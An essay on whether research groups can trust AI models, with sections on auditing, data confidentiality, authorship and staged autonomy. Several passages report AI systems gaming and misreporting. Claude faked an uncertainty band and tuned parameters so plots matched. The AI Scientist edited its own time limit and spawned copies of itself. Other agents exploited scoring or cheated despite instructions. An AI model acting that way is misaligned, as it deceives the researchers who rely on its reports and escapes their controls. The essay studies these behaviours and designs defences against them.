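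People disagree about whether we can trust AI or only rely on it. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), concludes that people can only rely on it, because an AI system has no feelings towards them and nobody can hold it responsible. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does with a rope, so people can trust objects too. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that teams of AI agents could become "epistemic actors", which propose and criticise theories instead of just extending what scientists can see or calculate. They want institutions to govern such systems as actors but still leave responsibility with human scientists.

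A research group can leave this dispute unsettled and ask who or what would provide each thing it expects from a colleague. In Nguyen's sense, the group already trusts a model whenever it stops checking the model's work, and nobody has a test for goodwill in Baier's sense. Honest reporting has to show in the model's behaviour. Confidentiality depends on the company that runs the model, whose staff can break a promise. Responsibility has to stay with somebody who can answer questions about the work.

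### A calculation that looked right

*Vibe physics*, by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, describes in unusual detail what dishonest-looking behaviour is like in practice. Schwartz spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a problem he might have given a second-year graduate student. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and he wanted a corrected prediction there. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check every step. He limited himself to giving Claude text instructions and did not edit any files.

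After three days he had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that agreed with a simulation. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ. He and Claude spent a couple more days correcting the draft, until Claude found no more errors when he asked it to check.

Schwartz then checked a plot with an uncertainty band that he had told Claude to build from three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude had left out one of the three because it made the band too wide, and had altered the curve to make it smoother. He calls the plot faked. He also found documents labeled as verification that contained coefficients that don't appear in the paper.

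He caught these problems by pressing Claude on terms that looked odd to him, having it write out calculations in much more detail than the paper needed, and making it run the cross-checks that specialists normally use, each of which exposed more bugs. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work. They found some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

The worst error, and the easiest to miss, was in the paper's central formula, on which everything else depended. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without changing it. It looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the error at first either. He needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. After he told Claude to derive the missing piece from first principles, it corrected the formula and redid the later calculations.

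Schwartz still thinks the collaboration was well worth it. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, and he is proud of the paper, which contains a new theorem. His account is one expert's experience with a model that newer ones have replaced, and he published it on Anthropic's website. It shows how a specialist can receive a convincing draft that a non-specialist would probably have accepted, but not how often this happens.

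### How often models cheat

Schwartz's plots misrepresented a result, but a system can also break the rules of a task without reporting anything false. Sakana AI described two examples in 2024, when it introduced The AI Scientist. In one run, the experiments took longer than the time limit, and the system edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another, it changed a script so that the script kept launching copies of itself. Sakana AI had set the time limit to keep control of the computing, but had left it in a file that the system could rewrite.

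Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. Some systems made real discoveries, and others exploited a badly worded goal. They illustrate the second kind with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, and so might hide things in the wrong cupboards. They think today's general models can make the problem worse, because a more capable system can find more ways around an instruction. Anecdotes can't show how common this is, though, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

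A few groups have counted how often AI agents cheat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because the research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that DeepMind had run 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and that 14% of the agents had cheated after DeepMind told them not to.

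These figures don't transfer directly to a laboratory, where the tasks and the opportunities to cheat differ. But they suggest that telling a model not to cheat is a weak safeguard, and that the rate of cheating depends heavily on how much of the check the model can see.

### Why an ordinary audit can miss this

The audit formulas assume that a check catches every kind of error about equally well, and that errors are as likely on the next task as on the audited ones. Both assumptions can fail when a model's output has been shaped to pass the check.

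Suppose a physicist thinks a calculation has an even chance of being right. A right calculation agrees with her simulation 95% of the time, and a wrong one agrees 10% of the time. If the two agree, the chance that the calculation is right rises to 90%. But if the AI model adjusts every wrong calculation until it agrees, the chance is only 49%, so the agreement is no evidence that the calculation is right, even though the plot looks just as convincing.

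The difficulty of the task matters too. Suppose that whenever a model fails to find a real result, it is equally likely to invent one or report the failure.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes out of 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Invented results | 1 | 30 |
| Admitted failures | 1 | 30 |
| Share of claimed successes that are false | 1% | 43% |

The model is equally prone to invent results in both columns. A group that audited it on easy tasks would measure a 1% error rate, and might then stop checking just as it started giving the model harder tasks.

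Adding more models as checkers helps less than it seems to. If three models each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss only one error in 125. But models trained on much of the same text are likely to share blind spots, as Schwartz found.

A random audit still works if it covers the same kind of work and uses a check that the model could not tune its answer to. For example, the researcher can hold back part of the data and test the result on it afterwards. She can also read the log of what the model changed, because a plot can look fine even when the model made it the wrong way, as happened with Schwartz's uncertainty band, which Claude had made.

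Another useful test is to give the model tasks that have no good answer. The materials group from the earlier examples could shuffle the strength measurements among its old panels, so that no recipe explains them, and ask the model which recipe works best. An honest model would report no clear pattern. A model that invents an answer on 14% of such tasks has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 30 tests. Even after 30 honest reports, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9% or 10%. The tests also have to look like ordinary work, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

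### Unpublished work on a company's servers

In two disputes in September 2026, researchers asked whether a company's model had benefited from private work they had typed into its products.

Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge wrote most of their proofs on fluid equations with the help of OpenAI's Codex. Just before they published, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its own agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He asked whether the model had used the pair's Codex sessions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company didn't answer when he asked about training. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

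Information could have reached OpenAI's effort by at least three routes, and the company's replies differ for each.

- **Someone, or an agent, could have read the drafts.** OpenAI denies this. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before they released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem.
- **The model could have learned from the drafts in training.** OpenAI called this unlikely but said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Removing names protects a person's privacy, but an idea for a proof is just as useful without its author's name.
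- **A rumour could have pointed OpenAI towards the problem.** OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort. Sam Altman wrote that the company was curious whether its model could do it too, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI followed its "cannot rule out" sentence with a more strongly worded statement to the New York Times a day after its announcement.

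The mathematics doesn't settle whether there was a leak. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler results are for different versions of the problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. But both built on the published strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so they could have arrived at similar methods without a leak. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) concludes that no evidence proves the pair's private work was used to train the model.

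The type of account may matter a great deal, because OpenAI can train on what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out, but by default does not train on business accounts. Live Science found it unclear which kind Buckmaster had.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre raised a similar concern about Anthropic's discovery of the ART enzyme system. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he said he had put drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of the same systems into his private Claude account. He can't show that any of it reached the model, and he doesn't think that is the most likely explanation.

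Anthropic's reply was firmer than OpenAI's first one, saying it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. However, Anthropic's *Model training notice* says the company may use conversations that people submit as feedback, that it flags for breaking its rules, or that users have agreed to share. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for two 2025 models, which lists data from users who had opted in. The reply to Mestre may refer only to the model that searched for ART, but outsiders cannot check.

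A company could do more to settle such a dispute by searching its training data for distinctive passages from the drafts and letting an independent examiner repeat the search. Researchers could make this easier by putting a harmless invented name in each private draft, such as a lemma named after a person who doesn't exist. If a later model uses the name, the draft has leaked, but the name's absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn an argument without retaining its name.

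Ilya Finkelstein, the molecular biologist, expects many scientists to hesitate to put unpublished results into these tools. A group that wants to use them should agree on which accounts its members may use, turn off training on its data where it can, and keep confidential conversations out of feedback forms. It should also limit what an agent with web access can read, because the agent could put a sentence from a private draft into a search query. For the most sensitive work, a weaker model on the group's own computers may be better.

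Baier's idea of betrayal fits this part of the relationship best. The researchers had counted on companies that, as Axios points out, can also compete with them using far greater resources. Their complaint is about those companies, not Claude's or Codex's behaviour.

### Who signs the paper

Journals credit authors for a paper and hold them responsible for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires every author to have contributed to the work, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work. Since 2023 it has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because chatbots can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity or originality.

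Accountability involves practical duties. If a reader finds a suspicious figure, an author has to produce the data, explain how the figure was made, and correct or retract the paper if necessary. The author's employer can investigate, and a bad explanation damages the author's reputation. A model may have no record of the project, and its developer may have withdrawn the version that worked on it. Jimenez and colleagues mention that the preprint server arXiv has publicised sanctions in response to invented citations, but penalties like these can deter only people.

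Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but arXiv's policy didn't allow it, for a reason he thought was good. His acknowledgements say that Claude performed all the calculations and prepared the manuscript, while he directed the project, validated the work and takes full responsibility for it. He also noticed a weakness in the usual reasoning, because graduate students are often authors of papers they can't fully understand, and everyone knows that the professor is to blame if something is wrong. Hardwig's 99 physicists are in much the same position. So an author doesn't have to understand every step, but each student or physicist can at least answer for their own part. Claude can't, so Schwartz had to answer for Claude's part as well as his own.

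The person who approves a machine-made result is therefore responsible for it, even if the model misled her. If Schwartz had published the faked uncertainty band, the error would have been his. The company still answers for its own claims and promises, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error. Not every paper follows this rule. The paper from Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the proof, named Claude as its author, but a reader who finds a mistake in it will still have to write to a person.

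Credit can be divided more finely than responsibility. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that the gluon formula depended on knowing which special case to look at, an insight that came from people and dates back to earlier published work. It also notes that OpenAI's prompt for one of the First Proof problems recommended a particular kind of argument and warned that the setup would be hard. Someone who reads only the solution would give the model too much credit. A contribution statement should therefore include the prompts, or at least any hints in them.

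In the Leiden declaration on the risks of AI for their field, mathematicians complain that developers don't always credit the human work behind their models' proofs, according to Clubic. Researchers also dispute credit with one another. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pressed for Alpöge's removal as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The Next Web could not verify either account of the private calls.

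### A prize from before AI

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to credit Alpöge with the Riemann hypothesis by awarding him the $1 million prize, according to its president, Martin Bridson, who says the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era". The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that discussions were still going on in December.

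How much of the proof came from Alpöge rather than Claude matters if the prize is for a person's mathematical achievement, but it may not if the prize is for establishing the theorem. The published accounts disagree about who found the chain of theta lifts. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. The comparison is a little unfair to Alpöge, who at least chose the approach for part of the proof.

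The institute does not have to decide soon, because its rules require a long wait after publication, and no journal had published a complete human-readable account by December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Navier–Stokes problem raises a different difficulty, because OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The rules also let the institute recognise earlier work that a solution depends on, so it could honour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without deciding what an AI system deserves.

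### Widening a model's role in stages

A new student usually starts with supervised work and gets more freedom as the group learns what she does well. A group can do the same with a model, as long as it decides beforehand what evidence would justify more freedom and what would take it away. One possible scheme has five roles:

| Model's role | Evidence that permits it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
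| **Adviser:** suggests papers, ideas and code | Written terms on what the company may do with the group's data | A leak, or a change in the terms |
| **Assistant:** does analyses, and a person checks every one | Good results on problems the group has already solved, with full logs | A concealed change to data, settings or results |
| **Analyst:** does one type of task, and people check a sample | An audited error rate below the limit for that task, and honest reports on tasks with no good answer | An error rate above the limit, a concealed change, or a new version of the model |
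| **Operator:** runs experiments within a fixed budget | A long clean record as analyst, and limits that the model cannot edit | Any attempt to get round a limit |
| **Planner:** chooses some of the group's questions | Earlier proposals that did as well as the group's own in a blind comparison | Projects that keep doing worse than the group's own |

The roles are assigned separately for each type of task. The materials group might let a model read microscope images as an analyst but still check every strength calculation the model does.

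An honest mistake and a concealed change should have different consequences. A wrong prediction about a panel counts toward the model's error rate, and the model keeps its role if the rate stays below the limit. If the model drops three weak panels from a dataset without saying so, it returns to the adviser role immediately, even if the conclusion turns out to be right. The group also has to recheck earlier results of the same type, because the model may have learned to pass the checks used on them. To become an assistant again, the model has to build a new record that includes the kind of task on which it hid the change.

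An operator's limits have to be built into the equipment and software. Jimenez and colleagues consider loosely worded instructions inadequate and want explicit limits on what an agent is authorised to do, records of its actions, and points at which a person has to approve the next step. The materials group could set its ordering system to accept orders of up to five panels ($2,000) from the model and to require a person's approval for a full batch of 50. The model shouldn't be able to edit that setting, as the example of the AI Scientist's time limit shows.

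Evidence that a model can be trusted as a planner takes the longest to collect, because the group has to carry out both its own proposals and the model's and wait for the results. The group could begin by giving the model a tenth of its budget for new questions, so that it would lose little money in a bad year.

In every role, a named member of the group approves the model's work and has to be able to explain it to a referee. If she leaves and nobody else can explain it, the model goes back to a role in which someone can check everything it produces, however good its record is.
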